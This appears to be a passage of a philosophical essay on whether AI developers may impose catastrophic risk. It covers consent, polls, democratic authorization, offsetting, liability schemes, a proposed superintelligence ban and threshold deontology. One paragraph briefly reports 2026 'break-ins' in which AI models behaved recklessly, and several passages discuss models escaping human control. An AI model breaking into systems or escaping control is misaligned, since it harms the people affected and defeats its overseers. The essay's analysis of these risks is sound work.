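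Whether the gamble is good for someone depends on their age and health. Suppose that building a powerful model now carries a 2% risk of killing everyone, but that if all goes well, the medicine it develops will prevent every death over the next ten years. The alternative is to wait ten years for a safe model. Building now would cut the risk of dying in that time from 60% to 2% for a man of 85, but double it from 1% to 2% for a healthy woman of 20. These figures are invented, but any gamble of this kind offers the most to people near death and the least to the young. Even the old man might refuse it if he has grandchildren, because it could kill them too.

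The argument is stronger in the earlier example of a careful company that lowers everyone's risk from 20% to 18% by joining the race. Everyone would choose 18% over 20%. But they would prefer to either the 5% that an agreement among the leading developers would bring, so choosing 18% over 20% does not mean they approve of the race.

A more basic objection is that a hypothetical contract is, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked, no contract at all. Surgeons guess what a patient would want only when they cannot ask. As Pace pointed out, the people AI threatens can be asked, and pollsters have already asked some of them.

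### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, describes superintelligence as AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatures.

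The public-support condition is separate from the safety condition, so the ban would stay in place if scientists agreed that the technology was safe but most people still did not want it. That fits the idea that people have a say over risks to their lives, as well as an interest in keeping those risks low. The statement leaves open how much support is enough and which public has to give it. Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the institute, said in the announcement that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute had asked, although it had asked only 2,000 Americans.

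### What the polls found

That survey, described in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found little support for building superhuman AI under present conditions. Later polls had broadly similar results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers both superhuman AI and rules for today's companies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, and Common Dreams reports one by Data for Progress on a proposal in Congress. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover the pace of AI in general.

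| Poll | Whom it covered | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, Sept 29–Oct 5, 2025 | When developers should build superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 10–11, 2026 | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
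| Data for Progress, from Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | Pausing advanced AI for a time and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 2,140 US adults, Sept 24–28, 2026 | The speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette, from Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, late September 2026 | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |
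| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | What US companies should do about the pace | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The Future of Life Institute was campaigning for a ban when it published its poll, and its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. He was counting everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible", though about three in ten chose neither that nor a halt. Data for Progress combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so respondents could not support only one. AP-NORC recruits its panel by probability sampling, which makes its result more reliable than one from an opt-in online panel, but its question did not mention superintelligence.

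In polling by the AI Policy Institute, support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When it was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Other pollsters also found more caution than outright opposition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

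The polls count heavily against the claim that people would accept the present gamble if asked, though they do not show that most Americans would refuse superintelligence forever. A company that relies on hypothetical consent has to explain why its guess about people's wishes should matter more than their answers. But a favorable poll would not be enough to authorize the company, because people who answer a few questions online have not had to study the risk or decide anything, and changing their minds later would have no effect.

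### Authorization by a public body

Häggström thinks that, despite the veto dilemma, companies need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole before they go ahead. This would require elections in which AI risk is the central issue and voters understand it. A nuclear power station gives some idea of how such authorization could work. Its neighbors have no individual veto, but a regulator licenses the station under a law that their representatives passed, and can order it to close.

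*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) explains why a public body has to be involved: law has a special claim to legitimacy because the political community is its author. A company cannot get the same standing just by being open. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) argues that transparency about the principles Anthropic wrote to guide its models is not democratic authorization, however much serious thought went into them. A developer that publishes risk reports also lacks this authorization, because it tells people about a danger without asking whether they accept it.

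Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, adds that nobody should leave such decisions entirely to people with vast amounts of money or power at stake. He also does not trust people to think critically about a system's dangers after they have spent years making it safe. While at OpenAI, he was uncomfortable that the chief executive could overrule the company's safety advisers. He wants decision-makers to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, including from people outside the United States.

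Voters cannot authorize a risk they do not know about. Saunders points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress, and he thinks fear of helping an enemy justifies secrecy only when there is evidence of a specific threat. Officials could also ask about hypothetical situations without revealing what any laboratory has built. For example, a legislature could decide now what level of risk would rule out a training run.

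The public must also be able to say no. Voters cannot do that in an election if every serious candidate would let the companies continue, or if they do not believe the candidates who promise otherwise. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than favored either party on the issue. If voters care more about prices or immigration, a candidate's victory is also little evidence of what they think about AI.

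Finally, the public must be able to withdraw its consent. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) treats this power as part of democratic legitimacy and proposes letting members of the public collectively raise problems with AI systems already in use. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, and withdrawing consent would not shut down a system that had escaped human control. The public would have to authorize either kind of system before release, or before training begins if the system might escape during training. It would be more sensible for the public to approve one stage at a time than to give a developer permanent permission to build future systems.

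### What existing law authorizes

A developer does not have the public's permission merely because no law forbids its work. A legislature may fail to pass a law because it is deadlocked, badly informed or busy with other things. Mousicos reports that the United States had passed no federal laws on AI by late October 2026. Yet in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, so it would be odd to treat the lack of such a requirement as the public's decision to do without one.

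The European Union comes closer to democratic authorization because elected governments and a directly elected parliament adopted its AI Act, giving the European Commission a democratic mandate that no developer can claim. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

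These powers meet part of the third condition, because the Commission can withdraw a dangerous model from sale in Europe. However, the Act does not require developers to get approval before training a model, and the Commission cannot stop an American company from training one in the United States. If that model escaped, it could harm Europeans even if it had never been on sale in Europe. Article 2 of the Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which may put much of a company's internal testing beyond the Commission's reach. The Commission can punish developers and restrict their sales, but Europeans have not authorized any developer to risk a global catastrophe.

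### Whom a vote cannot bind

Suppose the United States held a well-informed referendum and voted to let its companies go ahead. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and they could not accept the risk on behalf of Indians or Nigerians, just as the taxi passengers could not accept it on behalf of the cyclist. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas for the principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Under that principle, foreigners should also have a say in a decision that creates a global risk.

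Opinion abroad may differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in 2025, 59% of respondents worldwide thought AI products offered more benefits than drawbacks, although 52% said the products made them nervous. People in Southeast Asia were among the most optimistic. These respondents were judging products, so they did not authorize a risk of extinction either. An international treaty could provide better authorization, but if every country could block it, Hansson's dilemma would arise again with governments in place of individuals. An unelected government also has a weak claim to accept a deadly risk on behalf of its people.

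Even a worldwide majority vote would not secure the consent of the people who voted against. If 60% of humanity accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe, the other 3.2 billion people would face it without having agreed. No majority may vote to take a healthy person's organs, even to save five patients, because on Quinn's view that person's body does not belong to the community.

Majorities impose deadly risks when they set speed limits and license power stations, and most people think this is permissible. These risks are small for each person, the people who bear them usually share in the benefits, and voters can lower the speed limit after a bad year. A vote can fairly settle disagreements about how to manage such risks, because people have to live together under a single rule. A 1% chance of killing everyone is a much larger risk to each person, and nobody could reverse the decision afterwards.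 Public authorization would answer the complaint that a company had given itself the authority to risk other people's lives, but not the complaint of someone who had voted no and was about to die. A legitimate public body should therefore approve only activities whose chance of killing everyone is far below 1%.

Children, who number more than two billion, cannot vote. Parents may agree to a dangerous operation that their child needs, but not enter the child in a dangerous experiment for other people's benefit. The gamble would be a bad one for the healthy 20-year-old in the earlier example and for most children, so adults who hope AI will cure their own illnesses represent young people poorly.

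People who are not yet born raise a different problem. If a catastrophe killed everyone now alive, they would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether their never existing would wrong anybody. But if humanity survived under the permanent control of an AI system, later generations would live with a decision they had no part in and could not undo. A present majority may make decisions for its descendants, as it does when it builds a city, but it has a much weaker claim to make one that takes away their power to decide for themselves.

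### Technologies that nobody voted on

Developers can reply that nobody held a referendum on cars, electricity or the internet. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, including pedestrians who never wanted cars. If it were wrong to introduce a technology without a vote, they could argue, it would have been wrong to introduce most modern technologies.

This is a good reply to the claim that every new technology needs public approval in advance. But societies introduced cars gradually and could add traffic lights and seat belts as they learned the dangers. They could make no such corrections after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The closest precedent for that kind of risk is the Trinity test, and the physicists' decision to go ahead without telling the public is not a good model.

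A public veto would also have victims. A patient with a fatal disease may want AI research to move as fast as possible, and may have as little influence over an election as the people who want it to stop. On Kamm's account, the patient's claim is weaker than that of someone the model would kill, but it is not negligible. Healthy voters may find it too easy to ignore.

The best way to limit this delay is to require authorization for fewer things. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests thresholds so that the public decides only the matters where legitimacy is most in doubt. A program that reads scans or searches for new antibiotics need not wait for a vote, but a training run that its own developer thinks might end in catastrophe should. Some patients would still have to wait for discoveries that only the more dangerous model could make. Their representatives could argue for a higher limit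 on risk, and the public might agree to one, but neither the patients nor a company acting on their behalf could raise it for everyone on their own.

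## Compensation, offsetting and the case for prohibition

A company that imposes risks without anyone's consent might still hope to make them acceptable through offsetting or compensation. It could lower some other risk by at least as much as it raises this one, which philosophers call offsetting. Or it could compensate people, either for bearing the risk or for any harm that results. Airlines already sell carbon offsets to passengers, and carmakers pay the victims of faulty brakes.

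### Cleaning the river

A man's motorboat trip on a river releases 100 units of a toxin. By itself, this would cause, on average, one extra cancer death in the town downstream. But he also runs an extractor that removes 100 units of the same toxin from the water. The case comes from the philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity, who think the trip is permissible because the townspeople are in no more danger than if the man had stayed at home. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* explains and then criticizes their theory.

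Unruh says much the same about Anna, a factory owner who releases extra waste into a river and filters out an equal amount. But if Anna filters the water along only one bank, people on the other bank are in more danger, and helping their neighbors does not cancel that. Cleaning the air instead would not help either, since Unruh considers each kind of harm separately. And if the filter started working only a year after the waste went in, the residents would still spend that year in greater danger.

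Clara, another of Unruh's characters, has a phone app that adds up the risks she imposes. Whenever she drives home after a night of drinking, the app lowers her score again by giving to charity or buying fair-trade goods. Her score never stays high for long, but the pedestrian she might hit doesn't benefit from these offsets.

An AI company would be like Clara if it trained a model with a 1% chance of killing everyone and paid for malaria nets to make up for it. To match 80 million expected deaths, it would have to save 80 million lives, which would cost $400 billion at $5,000 per life. Even then, it would have put everyone at risk and benefited only some of them. Anyone who accepts this kind of offsetting has to say which wrongs it can make up for. If there is no limit, a rich man may murder his wife as long as he donates enough afterwards. If only lesser wrongs can be offset, people will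 be allowed to offset one act but not another that is almost equally bad.

The company could do better by paying for vaccines that protect the same people its model endangers. Unruh imagines someone adding poison to a cup of coffee that already contains some, and then adding an antidote. If the antidote neutralizes the poison, the rule against doing harm seems not to apply. She is less sure about an antidote that instead strengthens the drinker's heart, leaving their overall chances the same, but leans towards treating it as compensation for a harm. A vaccine against the pathogens that the model could help someone design comes close to the first case, while a program that prevents as many deaths from ordinary flu is more like the second.

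Loss of control is harder to offset because nobody yet has a way to remove that risk as a filter removes pollution. Research on how to control powerful models could fail, or it may succeed only after the company has trained its own model.

### Paying the neighbor to stay at home

In practice, the offset a developer is most likely to offer is safety research that makes its rivals' models less dangerous. Barry and Cullity would give it little credit for this. They distinguish between removing a danger, which they call sequestering, and preventing other people from adding to it, or forestalling. Suppose the man with the boat has no extractor, but his neighbor Ned is about to make an identical trip. The man pays Ned to stay at home and goes out himself. The river is no dirtier than if he had done nothing, yet Barry and Cullity think he acts wrongly, because they compare the danger downstream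 with what it would have been if neither man had gone boating. By that standard, he has added one expected death.

The careful company in the earlier example looks worse under Barry and Cullity's theory, because the full 6% risk it added counts against it and it gets no credit for cutting its rivals' risk by eight percentage points. The company also can't offset risk with work it already owes. In another of their cases, the townspeople hire the man to remove 100 units of toxin, and he removes them but then puts 100 units back with his boat. A developer would be in the same position if it tried to offset risk with research that it had promised the public or needed to repair models it had already released.

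Berkey thinks this is too strict. He supposes that running an extractor would cost the man $100, and that Ned would also stay at home for $100. Since the man could go boating with the extractor, the townspeople have much less to complain about if he pays Ned instead. According to Berkey, the trouble in the original case is that the man takes advantage of Ned's bad intentions to justify something that nobody may do. That seems right, but it helps AI companies little. Stopping a rival would excuse a company only if it could have removed the same danger itself, and it can't remove the danger of loss of control.

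Some critics doubt that even sequestering carbon cancels the harm of emitting it. Emitting a ton and removing another may change the weather, so that a storm kills people in Manila instead of people in Miami. Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, accepts that offsets probably shift harms, but argues that this need not be unjust and that we cannot avoid it anyway. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, reply to a similar objection from Orri Stefánsson by distinguishing between possibly changing who gets hurt and making somebody's prospects worse. Ann, who swapped one loose rock for another on the bridge, only changed who might get hurt. The dispute matters for a pathogen that would kill some people and spare others, but not for extinction, in which the same people die whichever model is responsible.

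### Nozick on paying for harm

If a company cannot cancel a risk, perhaps it can pay compensation for it. The philosopher Robert Nozick believed in strong rights against interference. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why a society should forbid people to violate these rights instead of letting them do so if they pay full compensation.

Nozick thought payment was the sensible answer for some harms. A driver cannot know in advance whose fence the car might hit, and could not bargain with every owner on the route. But he had several reasons not to allow all harms on condition of payment. Full compensation leaves victims only as well off as they were, so whoever harms them keeps all the profit, whereas people who can refuse may hold out for a share. Compensation is also impossible when the victim dies. Finally, a general permission to harm and pay would spread fear. If anyone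 could break a stranger's arm at a fixed price, everyone would worry, and those whose arms were never broken would receive nothing for the worry.

Those who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation to the people they stop. Nozick's example is a man with epilepsy who might have a seizure at the wheel. He may never hurt anyone, and life without a car could be very hard for him, so the people who keep him off the road should make up for his disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They would owe nothing to a man they kept from playing Russian roulette on strangers, because that is not a normal part of life as driving is. Only a few companies train frontier models, so on Nozick's view a society that stopped them would probably owe them little.

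Nozick did not think a theory of rights could determine exactly how likely a harm must be before society may forbid the act. He considered forbidding it, allowing it if the risk-taker compensates the people who get hurt, and allowing it if the risk-taker compensates everyone exposed. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers what we owe people who suffer severe harm from activities that benefit society, such as driving to work. Unlike most car crashes, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate, so a developer that wanted to impose the risk and compensate for it would have to pay people beforehand, for the risk itself.

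*At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman, 2026) explains that American agencies put a price on small risks of death, using a "value of a statistical life" to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan) puts the figure at about $10 million. At that rate, a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000. Paying this to eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, more than six times what the world produces in a year. A company worth $800 billion that paid out its entire value could give each person $100, the price of a one-in-100,000 risk.

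The calculation applies an American figure to the whole world. Using lower figures for poorer countries would reduce the total, but only by treating the people there as cheaper to endanger. The calculation also assumes that people would take the money. Someone who received $100,000 in the mail and sent it back would still face the 1% risk, so paying people who can't refuse the risk doesn't replace getting their consent.

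### What a company can lose

The prospect of paying for a disaster also gives a company a reason to prevent it, but only up to the limit of what it owns. If a company worth $800 billion caused $5 trillion of harm, it could lose at most $800 billion, and its victims would bear the other $4.2 trillion. If the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year, the expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $8 billion. Shareholders would therefore expect to lose money by spending $20 billion a year on a safety measure that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $50 billion a year of expected harm.

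Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay all the damages a court might order. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks this is one reason developers spend too little on safety. He cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The company in the example could pay for Katrina's damage six times over, but for only 5% of the pandemic's cost.

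Even 16% is optimistic, because the company's shares would collapse as soon as the disaster happened. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect compensation. The company's managers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But Gabriel Weil, the law professor whom Filan interviewed, points out that people do not feel the loss of their own life as strongly as they would feel responsibility for eight billion deaths.

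### Ways to make developers pay

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model does even if it took every reasonable precaution, just as the keeper of an escaped tiger would. Weil would apply this rule to companies whose training or deployment of AI is abnormally dangerous. Its main advantage, he told Filan, is that the government does not need to know how to make a model safe. The companies have most of the expertise, and if they expected to pay for every accident, they would have to use it. A company that saw a one-in-a-million chance of extinction might then wait six months for better safety tools. But strict liability by itself does nothing about harms too large for the company to pay for.

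Weil would charge companies for disasters that nearly happened. In his example, a model does limited damage, but in a way that suggests it could have done far more. When the company released it, there was a one-in-10,000 chance that it would kill a million people, and a one-in-a-million chance that it would kill everyone. Those risks come to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths, which at $10 million each are worth $81 billion. The court would add punitive damages for those risks to the ordinary compensation for the harm done.

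The sum would have to be even larger if most risky releases never led to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the court would have to charge $810 billion each time to make the expected payment $81 billion per release, which is more than the company in the example is worth. Punitive damages therefore work best when a dangerous model is likely to cause smaller accidents first, and they fail completely if the first serious accident is so catastrophic that no court could award them afterwards.

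The break-ins of 2026 are the kind of event Weil has in mind, since the models' reckless behavior did limited damage but could have done much more. But American courts can now award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far these can exceed ordinary damages. Anthropic's part in the first break-ins looked more like negligence, so it probably would not have had to pay punitive damages. Anthropic also found three of the incidents by searching its own records, and then published them. If each disclosure could cost a company billions, other companies might search less thoroughly.

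A jury would also have to quantify the risk of harms that did not happen. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5%, while one in ten put it at 25% or more. Weil replies that jurors need to judge only what the company should have believed about one system, and that their mistakes will do little damage unless most of them are in the same direction.

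Nuclear power offers another model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American reactor has to buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the other reactors contribute too, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This guarantees that some money will be available, and it gives insurers a reason to inspect the plants. But the owners owe nothing beyond that limit, and Congress has to decide what to do for the remaining victims. A similar limit for AI would free developers from paying for the disasters that matter most. Insurers could not simply raise the limit, either. As Weil understands it, the largest policies now stop at about $10 billion, enough for around 1,000 deaths at the regulators' rate.

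Friedman proposes that developers share liability for catastrophes without such a low limit. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would pay the rest, each in proportion to the risk it posed. Because each company would lose money from its rivals' mistakes, it would have a reason to watch them and share safety tools with them. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to allow this.

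Companies might take more risks if they knew that others would help to pay. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the responsible company use up all its own money first, but he notes that a bankrupt developer's staff and technology could end up with a less scrupulous one. A bigger difficulty is how to measure riskiness. He mentions computing power, model size and revenue from AI, but these reflect a company's size more than its carelessness, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. The arrangement would also be hard to apply to developers in other countries.

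AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them interest each year. If an agreed type of disaster occurs, the fund pays out and the investors lose their money. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, for total interest of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. An independent index would rate each developer's safety practices, and those with worse ratings would pay more.

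The bond contract has to define what counts as a disaster. If payment depended on a court assigning blame, victims would wait years for money. An automatic trigger, such as a model gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would pay quickly but might pay out in the wrong cases. An AI disaster would also lower share prices, so investors would lose money on their bonds and their shares at the same time. AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would be useful, as a sign that the risk was higher than developers admitted. But the price of the bonds could never reflect the risk of extinction, because investors would die whether or not they had bought them.

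The table shows what each arrangement could contribute to a $5 trillion harm if there were five developers, each worth $800 billion.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Most it could pay | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The responsible developer | $800 billion | 16% |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer, before any catastrophe | Nothing towards this harm | 0% |
| Insurance and pooling on the nuclear model | Insurers and all developers | $16 billion | 0.3% |
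| Shared residual liability | All five developers | $4 trillion | 80% |
| Catastrophe bonds, at first | Investors | $500 million | 0.01% |

Shared liability does much better than the alternatives, though the 80% figure depends on all five companies keeping their value through a disaster that discredited their whole industry. Lawmakers could also combine several of these arrangements, or charge developers fees that pay for safety work in advance.

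Existing proposals for new liability laws are less ambitious. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective ones. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would instead shield developers from lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with their systems, as long as the developers disclosed how the systems work and had not been reckless. Congress had passed neither by late October 2026. In Europe, the Commission dropped its planned AI liability directive in 2025. But a revised directive on defective products, which member states have until December 9, 2026, to put into law, covers software, including AI, and makes producers strictly liable for deaths and injuries that defects cause.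 All of these measures deal with harms that a company can pay for.

### The argument for prohibition

A company building a model that might kill everyone cannot compensate the victims afterwards, and cannot afford to pay people beforehand for a serious risk. If it also lacks their consent, the only one of Nozick's options left is to forbid the project. A prohibition also has the advantage of applying before the disaster. It can carry prison sentences for managers, who cannot pass them on to an insurer or escape them through bankruptcy.

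This argument does not support forbidding every model that carries some risk. A company could in principle afford to pay everyone for a one-in-a-million risk, which would cost $80 billion at the American rate, or $10 per person, and it might argue that its products already benefit each person by more than that. The argument is much stronger when the risk is 1%. Evidence that a system was safe would remove the reason to forbid it.

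On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would permanently ban such systems. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

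Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But Cappelletti gave it little chance in a Congress under Republican control. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI.

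### Objections to the ban

Critics say the bill would forbid far too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors' press release said today's models can do both. Nobody could develop, own, fund or use such a system, even inside a company, and the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

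This objection is serious because a hospital that used a current model to look for flaws in its own software could be breaking the law, even though doing so puts nobody at risk of extinction. The sponsors could answer that they do want to stop today's most advanced work. They should then say so, because a pause on existing models needs a different defense from a ban on superintelligence. A better bill would set its limits by the estimated chance of a catastrophe, or by a combination of dangerous abilities, and would exempt people who only use a model that regulators have approved.

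Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, which is much less convincing. Drunk driving is illegal even when the driver hits nobody, and waiting for harm makes even less sense if it would leave nobody to punish or compensate.

A ban would also deprive people of the benefits of the systems it stopped, and a permanent ban would continue to do so even if researchers learned to build superintelligence safely. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem by specifying the conditions for lifting its prohibition. The bill pauses advanced AI only until there are rules for it, so most medical research could resume under those rules. Its permanent ban on anything that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks is harder to defend. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but a law that specified the evidence needed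 to lift it would give researchers a goal.

Rivals abroad, especially in China, could carry on if American companies stopped. Sanders told Cappelletti that the two countries would have to cooperate, and recalled that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. He has a point, but that treaty bound both sides. Until China agrees to something similar, an American ban would remove only the danger from American companies, though it might also slow foreign developers that learn from American models. A ban could include an offer to negotiate and a date for Congress to review the ban if other countries had refused.

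The philosophical objection is that society already accepts many risks whose victims cannot be compensated. A pedestrian killed by a car gets nothing from the driver's insurance, though the family may. Waisman discusses people who live near a factory, gain little from what it makes and may die early from its pollution. Regulators compare the cost of cleaner air with the value of the lives it would save, rather than closing every such factory. If an uncompensable risk of death were enough to justify prohibition, they would have to close the factories and ban cars.

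So the fact that victims cannot be repaid does not justify a ban by itself, and the case for one also depends heavily on the size of the risk. The factory's neighbors typically face a small extra chance of dying, and a court can still order the owner to pay their families and install better filters. A developer that imposed a 1% chance of death on everyone would be taking a risk that regulators would hardly let a factory impose on one street, and if everyone died, no families or courts would be left. If the risk were one in a million, the comparison with factories would be much fairer, and a company could reasonably ask for a license and strict liability instead of a ban.

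## Whether very high stakes override the duty not to harm

A developer that cannot offset its risk, pay for it or get people's consent can still argue that its model would prevent something far worse, such as an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by somebody else's AI. Immanuel Kant would have rejected this defense however bad the alternative was, since he endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Many philosophers who believe in constraints find that fanatical. They prefer threshold deontology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes as the view that constraints hold until the consequences of respecting them become bad enough, after which consequences determine what is right.

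In a simple version of the view, an act that harms people is permissible only if the harm it averts is at least T times the harm it does, where T is a fixed number. The earlier rule that nobody may kill one person to save fewer than 1,000 others sets T at 1,000. A consequentialist would set T at 1, and Kant would make it infinite.

Allowing harm takes much less to justify. Foot's driver may leave one man to die to save five, and he could surely do the same to save two. People may even let someone die without averting any greater harm, if a rescue would demand too much of them. But that permission may have a threshold too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is equally plausible that people's freedom to pursue their own projects gives way once the consequences are bad enough. High stakes could therefore weaken the dentist's excuse for not helping as well as the developer's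 duty not to harm.

T is a ratio, but a threshold could instead depend on how many more people an act saves than it kills. Killing one person to save 101 and killing 1,000 to save 1,100 both save 100 more people than they kill, but the ratios are 101 and 1.1. In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that people's judgments followed the ratio, and that their answers over four studies fitted threshold deontology. This suggests that threshold deontology is close to common sense, though not that it is right.

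### Where to put the threshold

The best-known attack on the view is *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), by the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. He argues against Michael Moore, who holds that nobody may torture one innocent person to save two or three, but that doing so becomes permissible when enough lives are at risk. Critics ask why the threshold should be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000.

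In a thesis, Cook explains why the philosopher Anthony Ellis thought nobody could say how many lives must be at stake to justify murder. Suppose terrorists will blow up a plane with 400 people on board unless we murder someone. If murdering one person to save one is wrong but murdering one to save 400 is right, murder must become right at some number in between. But on Ellis's view, the wrongness of murder does not come from its results, so there is no common scale on which to weigh it against the lives saved.

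Cook suggests replacing the single number with a range. For example, if killing would save between 50 and 100 lives, people may either kill or refuse to, and if it would save more than 100, they must kill. Cook would set the ends of the range by averaging the considered judgments of people in each culture. Alexander had already objected that even if almost everyone settled on 56, he would want a deeper explanation. Averaging is also little help with AI, because an AI catastrophe would kill people in every culture, including those with the highest thresholds.

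A threshold can exist even if nobody can say exactly where it lies. Nobody can say exactly how late a friend must be to have broken a promise to meet for lunch, but five seconds is not enough and three hours is. Heidi Hurd denies that thresholds are an arbitrary addition to deontology. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), she argues that the most stringent obligation prevails on both sides of the threshold. If she is right, crossing the threshold changes which obligation is most stringent without switching morality to a different set of rules.

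On another version of the view, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the harm, so stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby. Critics usually object that this turns deontology into a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the harm people do themselves. That may be true, but a company that had to count each death it caused as 1,000 deaths would still face a very strict rule. Cook adds that breaking a constraint remains wrong to some degree even when it is justified, so whoever breaks it may owe the victims an apology or other amends.

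### Trouble just below the line

Alexander's other objection concerns cases close to the threshold. Suppose the police may torture an innocent person only if this would save at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in several places and planted bombs beside them. The police torture his innocent mother until she reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, so it seems that the police must stop, and they will have tortured her to save one person.

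In another case there are 99 hostages, so the police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb. That brings the number to 100, so they torture the mother, and everybody survives. Even the man benefits, because the explosion might have injured him where he was before.

Cook thinks the police in the first case should continue, since the rescue of all 100 hostages is what justifies the torture. But if the terrorist stops talking after the fiftieth hostage, Cook has to say the torture was wrong from the start, even though the police could not have known this. It seems better to compare the harm still to be done with the lives still to be saved. The remaining torture will usually be shorter too, so saving fewer hostages may be enough to justify it.

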